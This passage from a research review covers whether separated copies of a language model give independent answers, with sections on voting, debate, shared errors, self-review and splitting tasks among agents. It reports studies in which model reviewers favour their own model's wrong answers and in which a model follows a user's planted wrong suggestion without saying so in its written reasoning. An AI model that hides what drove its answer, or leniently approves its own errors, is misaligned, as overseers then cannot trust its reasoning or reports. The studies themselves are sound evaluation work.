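| 7 billion | 42.2% | 48.0% | 57.8% | 60.0% |
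| 14 billion | 53.3% | 60.9% | 66.7% | 67.8% |

The changes in the vote amount to one or two problems, probably because the summaries moved wrong threads towards an answer that would have won the vote anyway. An organiser who can run 32 threads can get most of the benefit by keeping them apart and counting the answers. The summaries are more useful to someone who will read only one thread. Giving a thread the summaries least like its own generally helped more than giving it the most similar ones.

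Research on debate between models supports the same conclusion. In a debate, each copy answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasons, and then answers again. A vote usually decides the final answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the discussion from the effect of the vote on seven benchmarks. Voting on the initial answers alone produced most of the gain that earlier work had credited to debate.

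They also explain this with a mathematical model of debate in which each copy adjusts its belief according to the answers it sees. A copy that starts out wrong may move towards the truth, but one that starts out right may just as well move away from it, so the average belief in the correct answer isn't expected to change from round to round. This holds if copies respond to how many others gave an answer, but may not if they can recognise a better argument.

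### Talk on tasks with a score

In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) studied communication within teams of models on 11 tasks where a program can score every solution, including packing circles into a square, finding a short route through 50 or 100 cities, and designing a drug-like molecule. The teams used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as several copies of one model or as a mixture. They gave every arrangement the same limit of 200,000 tokens and converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

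The researchers compared each team with the same models working separately. Among copies of one model, the average score rose by 0.051 when they revised one another's solutions in turn, by 0.044 with a loop of criticism and revision, and by 0.012 with debate. In mixed teams, the same three methods lowered the score by 0.024, 0.035 and 0.078 respectively. The researchers call this loss an "interaction tax". It occurs when members of a mixed team read complete solutions and abandon their different approaches, and copies have fewer such differences to lose.

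Nearly all of the gain that copies made from revising in turn and from the criticism loop came from a single task, a problem about functions that is named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Without that task, the average gains would be close to zero. The best solution any of the models found for it was a trivial constant function, and criticism tended to steer them towards that solution.

The researchers also compared the teams with methods that use one model. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes N separate attempts (eight here) and a scoring program picks the best. On average, no team, whether it used copies or a mixture, beat the strongest single-model method for each task. This is a demanding standard because the strongest method varied from task to task.

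In a direct comparison, the criticism loop did worse than best-of-eight by 1.2 to 1.4 standard deviations on three tasks with Gemini, and by 1.3 and 2.6 on the two of these that the researchers repeated with GPT-4o. These effects are statistically large, but the practical difference could be modest. With Gemini, for example, the loop's route through 100 cities was about 5% longer. There was no real difference on the molecule task.

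Criticism did help on two tasks with strict rules. One was to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit, and the other was to choose numbers from 1 to 100 with no three evenly spaced. With Gemini, best-of-eight never produced a valid solution to either in 15 runs, while the criticism loop succeeded in 47% of runs on the first task and 73% on the second. Ann and colleagues argue that criticism works when the fault is easy to find. That fits the knapsack task, but three evenly spaced numbers are harder to spot than excess weight, and the loop did better on the number task. Repeated sampling may have been a poor method for both tasks, since all eight attempts could break the same rule.

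### What happens when people share answers

People also give more similar answers when they see each other's. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated the same quantity five times, and some could see other people's estimates between rounds. The estimates of those students moved closer together without making the group more accurate, and the students became more confident.

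In Joaquin Navajas's experiment, discussion instead made groups more accurate. A likely reason is that his participants could explain their estimates, while those in Zurich saw only numbers.

Brainstorming more closely resembles searching for solutions. Since the 1950s, experiments have repeatedly found that people who think of ideas alone produce more of them in total than the same number of people working as a group. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, traced much of this difference to waiting for others to finish speaking. When people sat in separate rooms but could speak only while nobody else was speaking, they produced far fewer ideas than people who could speak at any time.

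Copies of a language model don't have to take turns, so they avoid this problem even when they share their work. An organiser therefore can't use the human results to predict how much isolation will help copies think of new ideas. The Zurich experiment is more relevant, because just seeing other people's answers made its participants' own answers less varied.

### Tasks that reward separation

Separate attempts help most when someone can recognise a good answer. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, at least one of four ordinary threads was right on 47.2% of problems, but a majority vote was right on only 36.6%. Picking out the right answers would have gained more than ten points over the vote without changing the threads. The outlines, which required training, improved the vote by four points.

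Some tasks have results that are easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, writing a proof that software can check, or planning a route whose length is easy to measure. One success is then enough, so approaches that usually fail are worth trying. But the scoring has to measure the right thing. Ann and colleagues scored the final solutions with a stricter program than the one the models could use while working, and the two programs ranked the methods differently on three of nine tasks.

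Suppose the town asks ten copies of the analyst to plan the shortest route for a new water main. If nine followed the same main road and the tenth found a shortcut, the town would still benefit, because anyone can measure the routes on a map. If the copies instead estimate how much the old pipes leak, the town can't tell which estimate is closest. It can only average them or take the most common answer, so a single correct copy would have little influence on the result.

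## The errors that separated copies still share

In experiments so far, copies that never see each other's work tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions. These results mostly contradict the strong claim for isolation, that separated copies are as independent as different people. If that claim were true, a town that couldn't tell which of ten leakage estimates was closest could average them, and most of the error would cancel out. Different models share many of their mistakes too, so replacing the copies with a variety of models helps less than an organiser might hope.

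### Thirty copies estimating one quantity

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of copies on Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, such as how much coffee was drunk at a conference. Fifteen openly available models gave 2.51 million answers to 529 of these problems. They answered in teams of 2 to 30 copies, and in the first round no copy saw another's answer. Because the true values ranged from tiny fractions to very large numbers, the researchers measured errors in powers of ten. Depending on the model, a single copy was off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63% of the questions.

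Separate sampling made the copies independent only in a limited sense. Once the researchers subtracted the model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of two teammates were almost uncorrelated (between −0.010 and +0.032). But for the median model, 90.6% of the variance in error was specific to the question and so shared by every copy. Combining the copies' answers could therefore cancel little of the error.

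Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced error by a median of only 1.7% compared with a single copy, and by 5.4% at best. If the copies had been equally likely to err in either direction on each question, averaging would have reduced error by 74% to 79%.

All 15 models overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated those above a billion, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the question-specific error. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the rest. The models may have lacked the same knowledge, or the questions may have misled them, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

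The researchers then let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own over two rounds. In teams of five, this reduced the spread of the answers by 93%. With 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies gave the same final number on half or more of the questions. Yet the variance of the question-specific error changed by less than 1%, so the copies agreed more but were about as wrong as before. Averaging and debate together gave an error 2.1% lower than a single copy's, and required fifteen times as much generated text.

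In a second run of the experiment, some copies revised their answers without seeing the other copies' answers. They improved at least as much as the copies that debated, but their answers moved further apart. Reading other answers made the copies agree, and the small gain in accuracy seems to have come from answering again.

Making the answers more varied also helped little. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. In mixed teams of five models, the researchers gave each member a different method, such as comparing the quantity with a familiar one or setting upper and lower limits. This reduced the error by 4.6%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of changes tested.

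These results may not apply to the strongest models. The models in the experiment had between 3 billion and 72 billion weights, and the researchers switched off their thinking modes. The prompts also asked for the number before the reasoning. Copies that reason first might take different routes and vary more. But more reasoning does not always improve accuracy. When models had to list the factors in a calculation and leave the multiplication to a calculator, their error rose by about half an order of magnitude, because they often chose the wrong factors.

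Averaging also helps more when noise makes up more of the error. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the question-specific share was 76%, and a team of thirty copies of gpt-oss-20b had 21.7% less error than a single copy. Even on these questions, the median model's error fell by only 2.1%.

### Reviewers that accept their own model's mistakes

A reviewer might catch an error that a second attempt would repeat, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small models that read both images and text. Each model answered questions about medical images, then judged its own answers in a fresh context. Across the five sets of questions, the models accepted 68% to 76% of their wrong answers.

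The researchers tested whether these reviewers favoured their own model's errors or simply approved almost everything. Each reviewer judged wrong answers from all six models, again in a fresh context and with the author's identity hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were, all six reviewers were still more likely to accept errors from their own model, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a reviewer that accepts 50% of other models' errors would accept between 70% and 90% of comparable errors by its own model.

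An authorship mark can't explain this result, because there was none. A model might still prefer its own style of writing, but another test points to shared error. The researchers gave a fresh copy of a model questions that the model had got wrong, without showing it the first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the copy gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. That figure includes yes-or-no questions, on which a copy that guessed would repeat the error half the time. Still, most of the errors recurred when the copy couldn't anchor on the first answer.

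The reviewers also seemed to make little use of the image. When the researchers replaced it with a similar one, the reviewers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones.

Jin and colleagues then designed MirageCheck, which asks a fresh copy a narrower question. Suppose a model reports that an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, and a reviewer accepts this. In the first step, Contrast, a fresh copy answers the original question without seeing the model's answer. If the copy instead places the fluid around the right lung, the model turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the fluid?" In the second step, Measure, another fresh copy receives only the image and this question, and records what it observes. In the third step, Bind, the model receives that record and the two answers in random order, and decides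 which answer the record supports. The reviewer's acceptance stands only if the record supports the original answer.

In this procedure, the second answer only helps to establish what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. The table compares MirageCheck with three other ways of using the same model as a checker, with results averaged over the six models and five sets of questions. The shares of right answers accepted follow from the scores in the paper.

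| How the model checked an answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judged it in a fresh context | 84% | 73% |
| Answered again without seeing it, then compared | 95% | 90% |
| Described the image without seeing it, then judged it | 74% | 59% |
| MirageCheck | 62% | 40% |

A useful checker accepts right answers much more often than wrong ones. For MirageCheck the gap was 22 points, twice that of an ordinary fresh review, though it also rejected 38% of the right answers. Answering again was the worst check, because the second copy often repeated the first copy's mistake and so confirmed it. This check accepted even more wrong answers than the 79% repetition rate would suggest, perhaps because the model was also lenient in judging whether two answers matched. On one set of expert-level questions, every method was close to guessing.

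The researchers also fed the reviewers' verdicts back to the model over five rounds of revision. With ordinary reviews, its accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it stayed at 41.3%, so better checking prevented the decline but corrected few errors overall.

Every stage of MirageCheck used the same weights, which means the models could sometimes detect details they had failed to use when judging a whole answer. Some of the error copies share therefore depends on what the organiser asks them. The size of the problem may also depend on the subject and the model. These models had only about 4 to 8 billion weights. In a separate comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on ordinary ones.

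### Adding a different model to the review

If copies repeat one another's errors, an organiser could use a different model as the second reviewer. Song tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?* on the pieces Claude had written for *Cross-Context Review*, which contained 150 planted errors. The new reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

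The findings of two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52.2%. A Claude review overlapped by 46.1% with a GPT-5.4 review and by 36.5% with a Gemini 2.5 Flash review. The lower overlap between models could mean that they have different blind spots, but a reviewer that finds few errors will overlap less with any other reviewer, and Flash found only about a fifth of the errors.

The clearest result was that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%), a significant difference (p = 0.006). The percentages depended on which runs Song paired. Other combinations gave between 44.7% and 56.7% for the mixed pair and between 30.0% and 42.7% for two Claude reviews.

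The comparison doesn't show that the models' differences caused the gain, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. In the run Song used, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors and Claude alone found 56. Replacing one of two reviewers with a better one should help even if both have the same blind spots. Song therefore also compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

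A different model was not always a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 of 24% to 27%, depending on whether it saw the original request, compared with 28.6% for a fresh Claude session. The best reviewer may depend on the material. Claude did better than all the outside models on code but worse than all of them on the technical tutorials. Song did not test these differences for significance.

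A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Based on a keyword search, 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false findings appear to come from such gaps. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer had no information about it. A copy of the writer would be less likely to make that mistake.

Together, the reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors. They would have found about 64% if the two models had missed errors independently, so even models from rival companies still tended to miss the same ones.

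### Different models share errors too

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this tendency in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer.

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39 across 1,000 examples. By the formula for the effective number, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. The nine models' effective number was between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three sets of examples that Kohli used.

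| Set of examples | Majority of nine models | Best single model | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |

The panel did no better than its best member on the first set and did worse on the other two. Finding the best member requires questions with known answers, so a panel could still be the safer choice for an organiser who has no such questions.

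In Kohli's simulation, which allowed for differences in difficulty, the majority vote of nine independent voters with the same error rates was right about 94% of the time on the first set. The nine actual models were all wrong on 51 of the 1,000 examples, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes made up at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the right answers.

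Kohli also reports effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for human annotators on the three sets. These figures fit the common view that people are more independent of one another than models are, but they overstate the annotators' independence because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer. A mistake that most of them made would not count as an error.

The Fermi experiment compares copies of one model with different models on the same questions. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two copies and 0.59 for two different models. Thirty answers would therefore be equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers if they came from copies, and about 1.7 if they came from different models. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams of copies of those models. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič examined did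 better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Accuracy varied so much between models that a weaker model's lower accuracy usually outweighed the benefit of its different errors.

An organiser may reduce shared errors somewhat by choosing models that work differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts by compressing them in pairs. Texts that take up much less space when compressed together than separately have patterns in common. After adjusting for the texts' length and the characters they contained, the researchers found that models whose responses had fewer patterns in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks.

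Tieman and Markou then used this measure to choose groups of five models. In a majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability, but still far more than independent voters would give.

### One person asked twice

The closest thing to a team of human copies is one person who answers the same question several times. In a 2008 study, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions and then unexpectedly asked them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially after the three-week delay, but averaging the guesses of two people helped more. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig reported a larger gain when people reconsidered the question from a different premise before guessing again.

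A much larger test later came from a Dutch casino chain, whose visitors guessed in 2013, 2014 and 2015 how many small objects were in a container shaped like a champagne glass. The closest guesses won or shared €100,000. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) used 1.2 million of these guesses to compare repeated guesses by one person with guesses by different people. The average of five guesses by one person was about as accurate as the average of 1.4 to 1.7 guesses by different people. Ten guesses by one person were equivalent to guesses by 1.6 to 2.0 people, and an unlimited number would have been equivalent to guesses by about 1.6 to 2.1.

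There is a limit because repeated guesses remove only the noise and leave the person's own bias. Let σ² be the variance of one person's noise and τ² the variance of personal bias from one person to another. Leaving aside any error that everyone shares, an unlimited number of guesses by one person leaves a variance of τ². Averaging one guess each from T people leaves (σ² + τ²)/T. The two are equal when

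T = 1 + σ²/τ²

Some of the casino visitors got better at the task between guesses. Without that improvement, T was about 1.5, because personal bias varied about twice as much as noise.

The 1/ρ limit on the effective number of copies has the same form, with question-specific error in place of personal bias. In the Fermi experiment the limit was only about 1.1, so people seem to gain more from a second guess than those models gained from a second copy. The comparison is rough, because the models answered hundreds of different questions and the casino's visitors answered one a year.

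The casino's visitors also shared an error, which averaging across people could not remove. In 2015, more than 160,000 people took part. The geometric mean of their guesses was 86% too high, even though it reduces the influence of very high guesses. The ordinary average was about ten times the true number.

A person's two guesses became more independent as the time between them increased. Averaging the guesses reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% when the person made both at once, and by about 30% when they were more than five weeks apart. Over the same range of delays, the correlation between the guesses fell from more than 0.8 to about 0.5. Visitors chose when to guess, so the delay may not have caused all of these changes. Van Dolder and van den Assem also note that an earlier attempt to replicate the benefit of delay failed.

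Delay may work partly because people forget how they reached their first guess. A fresh copy has no memory of an earlier guess, so it already has that advantage. But in five weeks a person may also learn something or think of a new approach. A copy gains nothing from waiting unless the organiser puts something new in its context.

### Recognising expertise that no copy has

Shared limits are also the basis of an objection to HCH, the imaginary arrangement in which Hugh consults copies of himself. Suppose Hugh has to choose between two engineers, one who understands old iron pipes and one who only sounds as if he does. If Hugh can't tell which is which, neither can a copy. Hugh could ask the copy to find a third person who can tell, but then he would have to judge whether that person can. Critics conclude that more copies can't solve this problem, because Hugh and his copies lack the same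 background knowledge at every step.

Hugh might not notice the problem by watching the copies work. If they overlook a question that he doesn't know is important, their answer will look complete to him. He could ask them what else he should be asking, but a question that never occurs to him may not occur to them either.

Critics also worry that mistaken arguments could spread up the tree, because each copy passes on the answers from below that it finds convincing. A mistaken argument that appeals to Hugh is likely to appeal to every copy on the way up, and in a very large tree the copies will be choosing the most appealing arguments from among many.

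Defenders of HCH reply that it could be extremely inefficient and still give good answers. An unlimited tree could spend more than 99% of its effort on checking. Hugh could pass the whole question to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise one another as scientists do. If they failed, a cautious Hugh might say that he didn't know, which would be better than a confident mistake. But this assumes that Hugh knows how to organise so much checking and use the results, and the critics point out that few people can do this well even for simple tasks.

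Another reply is to replace Hugh at each point in the tree with a better reasoner, such as a hand-picked team of experts with good tools and plenty of data. The team would have fewer blind spots than one person, but every copy would share those that remained. Critics want an advance list of everything the team must be able to do. Defenders answer that if anyone could write a complete list, the system would need much less human judgement.

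The two sides also disagree about what to infer from real organisations. Defenders blame much of organisations' failure on conflicting interests among members, which copies of Hugh would not have. Critics respond that even small companies whose staff want the same thing struggle to coordinate, because it is hard to explain a goal fully or to work out whose contribution mattered.

A more practical reply is to let the copies run experiments. Hugh may be unable to judge the two engineers by listening to them, but he could ask each to predict the condition of ten buried pipes, then dig up the pipes to check their predictions. He would no longer have to recognise expertise. MirageCheck gives this reply some support, since models that had accepted a wrong answer could sometimes reject it after looking for one particular detail. But someone still has to think of the right test, and a team that doesn't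 know how old iron pipes fail may not think to dig them up.

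## Giving each copy a different subquestion

A copy that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again in a fresh context, but it may do better on a different question. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a chatbot that lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", the chatbot correctly answers Chicago.

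A new question can help because answering it takes different knowledge. A copy asked for New York politicians probably thinks of people connected with New York, including Clinton, who was a senator for the state. A copy asked where she was born has to recall one particular fact. A new question can also hide the conclusion its answer is meant to support. A copy of the analyst can count last year's repairs on one street without knowing whether a high count would help the case for new water mains. MirageCheck relied on both effects when it had a fresh copy examine one detail of an X-ray.

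### Checking a draft one claim at a time

In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes a draft, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers those questions, and then revises the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues suspected that a model would repeat the draft's errors if it could see the draft while answering, so they compared three versions. In the first, the model could see the draft. In the second, it answered all the questions together in a context without the draft. In the third, called the factored version, it answered each question in a separate context, also without the draft.

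The paper tested Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, on 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" The totals below follow from its averages.

| How the model answered | Correct names | Wrong names | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 33 | 165 | 17% |
| Checked with the draft in view | 23 | 55 | 29% |
| Checked in one context without the draft | 21 | 38 | 36% |
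| Checked in a separate context for each question | 21 | 44 | 32% |

Most of the improvement came from asking different questions. Checking with the draft in view removed 110 wrong names, and hiding the draft removed 11 to 17 more. Hiding the draft mattered more on a harder set of lists, such as orchids native to Vietnam. There, checking raised the share of correct items from 12% to 15% with the draft in view and to 21–22% with it hidden. Separating the questions from one another had no consistent benefit.

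The checks also removed about a third of the correct names. They were better at exposing wrong names than at finding missing ones, because the questions came from the draft.

A subquestion can only bring out what the model knows. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tried Chain-of-Verification on four newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. It gave no real improvement on any type of claim they tested, including molecular formulas. Most of the wrong formulas were for rare or recent compounds. When the models tried such a formula eight times, they tended to give several different wrong answers and never the correct one. The disagreement showed that the model was unsure, but rewording the question could not supply a formula it had never learned. Checking the formulas against a database reduced the share of wrong formulas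 from 22% to 4%.

Developers can also train a model to run such checks by itself. Each training example in *Do I Really Know?* (2026) contains a first answer, a reworded question, an answer to that question written without access to the first answer, and a revised answer. A more capable model writes the reworded questions, so the trained model learns some of what it knows about what to ask.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

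*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called factored decomposition, which splits up the work of answering a question rather than checking an answer, as Chain-of-Verification does. One run of a model receives the question and writes subquestions. For example, to find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it asks when each band formed. Separate runs answer the subquestions without seeing the original question. The model then writes further subquestions if it needs them, and a final run answers the original question using all the answers to the subquestions.

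The researchers mainly wanted to improve faithfulness, the extent to which a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They ran a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests. In one experiment, they planted a mistake in the reasoning and recorded how often the final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. If a model follows such a suggestion without mentioning it, its written reasoning is unfaithful.

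| Method | Accuracy | Points lost after a wrong suggestion | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 86.0% | 21.3 | 9.6% |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 29.1 | 28.7% |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 9.2 | 33.6% |

The middle row separates the effect of subquestions from the effect of isolation. Writing subquestions made the final answer much more sensitive to a planted mistake, and separating the contexts added only a little. When the researchers instead cut the reasoning short, most of the added sensitivity came from separating the contexts. Separate contexts also made the model far less likely to follow the wrong suggestion, probably because the suggestion was absent from the runs that answered the subquestions. It was still present in the runs that wrote the subquestions and combined the answers, which may be why accuracy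 fell at all.

Separation accounted for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated a subquestion that had already gone unanswered. But factored decomposition did better than ordinary chain of thought after a wrong suggestion, with about 73% of answers right compared with about 65%. It would do better overall if more than about a third of questions came with a wrong suggestion and the rest came with none.

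Greater faithfulness has a drawback too. If the final answer depends on the subanswers, a wrong subanswer is more likely to make it wrong.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Copies can also waste effort by choosing the same part of a job. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. They worked in separate contexts on a shared codebase, with no agent in charge. Each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem and created a file to tell the others it had taken it.

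This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. The approach stopped working when they moved on to the Linux kernel, which was one very large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

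Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that could already compile the kernel. For each agent, a program chose most of the kernel's files at random and compiled them with GCC, leaving the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the new compiler's files, and the agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those with GCC as well. Since the agents had different files, they found different bugs.

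After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing costs, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working kernel for three processor families. The report shows that separate contexts and sampling noise were not enough to make identical agents work on different bugs. It doesn't compare the team with a single agent, so the overall benefit of using a team is unclear.

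Choosing files at random meant nobody needed to know where the bugs were. But some pairs of files failed together even though each file worked separately. Finding those pairs required another search after the new compiler could handle every file by itself.

### Dividing up research

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, gives several reasons for using separate contexts to search for information. A lead agent plans the research and gives each subagent a different part. The subagents read large amounts of material and return only what matters, so the lead agent's context stays short. Each subagent has its own instructions and chooses its own path through the material, so its findings depend less on where another search started. Several contexts can also hold more reading and reasoning than one.

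One of Anthropic's test questions asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. A single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer, but a team of agents succeeded by dividing up the work. Across Anthropic's internal research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent.

That figure is weak evidence about independent judgement. The lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, so the team was not made up only of copies. The team probably also used far more text than a single agent would. Compared with a chat, Anthropic reports, an ordinary agent uses about four times as many tokens and a team uses about fifteen times as many. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that such teams work mainly because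 they help use enough tokens on the problem.

The subagents also needed precise instructions to avoid repeating one another's work. When the lead agent asked only for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others did the same research on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic's engineers now have the lead agent specify each subagent's objective, the form of its answer, the sources to use and the limits of its task.

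### Parts that have to fit together

A list of board members is easy to divide among copies because one company's board doesn't affect another's. Similarly, the town could have six copies of the analyst each estimate the cost of new pipes in one district. The total is the sum of their estimates, and a mistake about one district doesn't change the estimates for the others.

Suppose two copies each plan half of a new water main that must cross a river. One half starts in the north and the other in the south, and they can meet at a bridge or a tunnel.

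| Crossing | Cost of northern half | Cost of southern half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | $4 million | $9 million | $13 million |
| Tunnel | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |

If each copy looks for the cheapest plan for its own half, the northern copy chooses the bridge and the southern copy chooses the tunnel, so the pipes don't meet. If the northern copy decides first and tells the other, the pipes meet at the bridge, but the town pays $3 million too much. The organiser can avoid both problems by asking each copy what its half would cost with each crossing. That works because the copies share only one choice. If they shared five choices with four options each, each copy might have to price 1,024 combinations, and it would be easier to let one copy plan the whole route.

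Yan (2025) argued in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* that most real tasks have hidden choices of this kind. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, two subagents build a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The background might look like it belongs to a different game, and the bird might not move like the original. Giving both subagents the full instructions wouldn't be enough, because each would still choose a visual style without seeing the other's work. Yan recommended that agents share their full histories and that developers avoid, by default, designs that don't allow this.

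The argument is mainly about agents that each produce part of one product. Yan accepted that a subagent could usefully answer a well-defined question, and Anthropic agreed that most coding has fewer parts that can be done independently than research does. In a follow-up the next year, *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reported that Cognition had found teams that worked, mostly by letting several agents contribute ideas while only one changed the code. Teams of agents that all write at once were still not widely used. Yan pointed out that demonstrations such as the C compiler have a simple test of success, which most software lacks.

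### Measuring how far a task splits

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to describe which tasks can be split. It treats a job as a series of steps and links one step to a later one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later one go noticeably worse. A bridge edge is a link whose removal would split the steps into two unconnected groups. It is a good place to divide the work because only one result has to pass between the groups.

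Splitting there also reduces how much text the model rereads. Suppose a job has ten steps of equal length, and at each step the model rereads all the earlier ones. In a single context, that makes 45 rereadings. If the job splits into two groups of five, each group needs ten, and rereading the first group's result at each step of the second adds five, for a total of 25.

The researchers compared a single agent with three existing methods for splitting tasks and with their own method, SAIGE. SAIGE starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge edge, and subagents look up one another's results when they need them. The table shows the scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

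| Type of task | One agent | Existing splitting methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work at a computer's command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole software library | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday assistant tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The three existing methods lowered performance on both kinds of coding task. On research and everyday tasks, two of them did better than a single agent, and SAIGE did better still. The pattern was much the same with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to bridge edges, which they found were rarer in coding. But they give an average count only for the everyday tasks, so the paper doesn't show how closely the benefit follows the number of edges.

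Part of the gain probably came from shorter contexts. On the research and everyday tasks, single agents tended to lose track as their contexts grew, and they stopped before finishing. The savings in text were small in practice, because the calculated savings depend on knowing the right split in advance. On everyday tasks, SAIGE read 185 million tokens, compared with 189 million for the single agent and between 218 and 233 million for the existing splitting methods.

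More agents didn't keep helping. SAIGE's score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 with a limit of four agents to 64.0 with a limit of six. These tasks had an average of 2.8 bridge edges, which would divide a job into about four parts.

Splitting a task can work better when the instructions clearly state each part's inputs and outputs. In *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave agents written guides for 64 long tasks. An agent could either read a guide in its own context or pass it to a subagent. With guides written by people, which rarely stated the expected inputs and outputs, a single context worked as well or better for every model. With new guides that stated these and a procedure, subagents did better, especially for smaller models, though they used many more tokens.

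However, the researchers produced the new guides from successful attempts at the same tasks, so the guides drew on knowledge of how each task had come out. An organiser facing a new problem doesn't have that knowledge.

### The copy that chooses the questions

In most of these systems, one copy writes the subquestions. Its view of the problem then reaches every other copy through them, even if the copies never see one another's work. If the analyst asks her copies how old pipes fail, what new ones cost and how long the work would take, they may answer all three questions correctly. But if much of the leakage comes from excessive water pressure, the town might do better to install cheap valves, and no copy will suggest this because no question mentions pressure.

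Such a framing error can be harder to notice than an ordinary shared error. The copies answer different questions, so their answers don't conflict, and each may pass a careful check. Having other copies write the questions would help only if the analyst might have thought of pressure on another attempt.

Yuan and colleagues describe a framing error in a task where agents had to make the game Doom run on a simulated processor. The settings for building the game depended on how the simulator arranged its memory, but the plan that divided the task left out this link. One agent kept adjusting settings that had nothing to do with the fault, while another kept testing the game and asking for a new version. They repeated these steps without progress because neither had been told about the link, which would have explained the failure.

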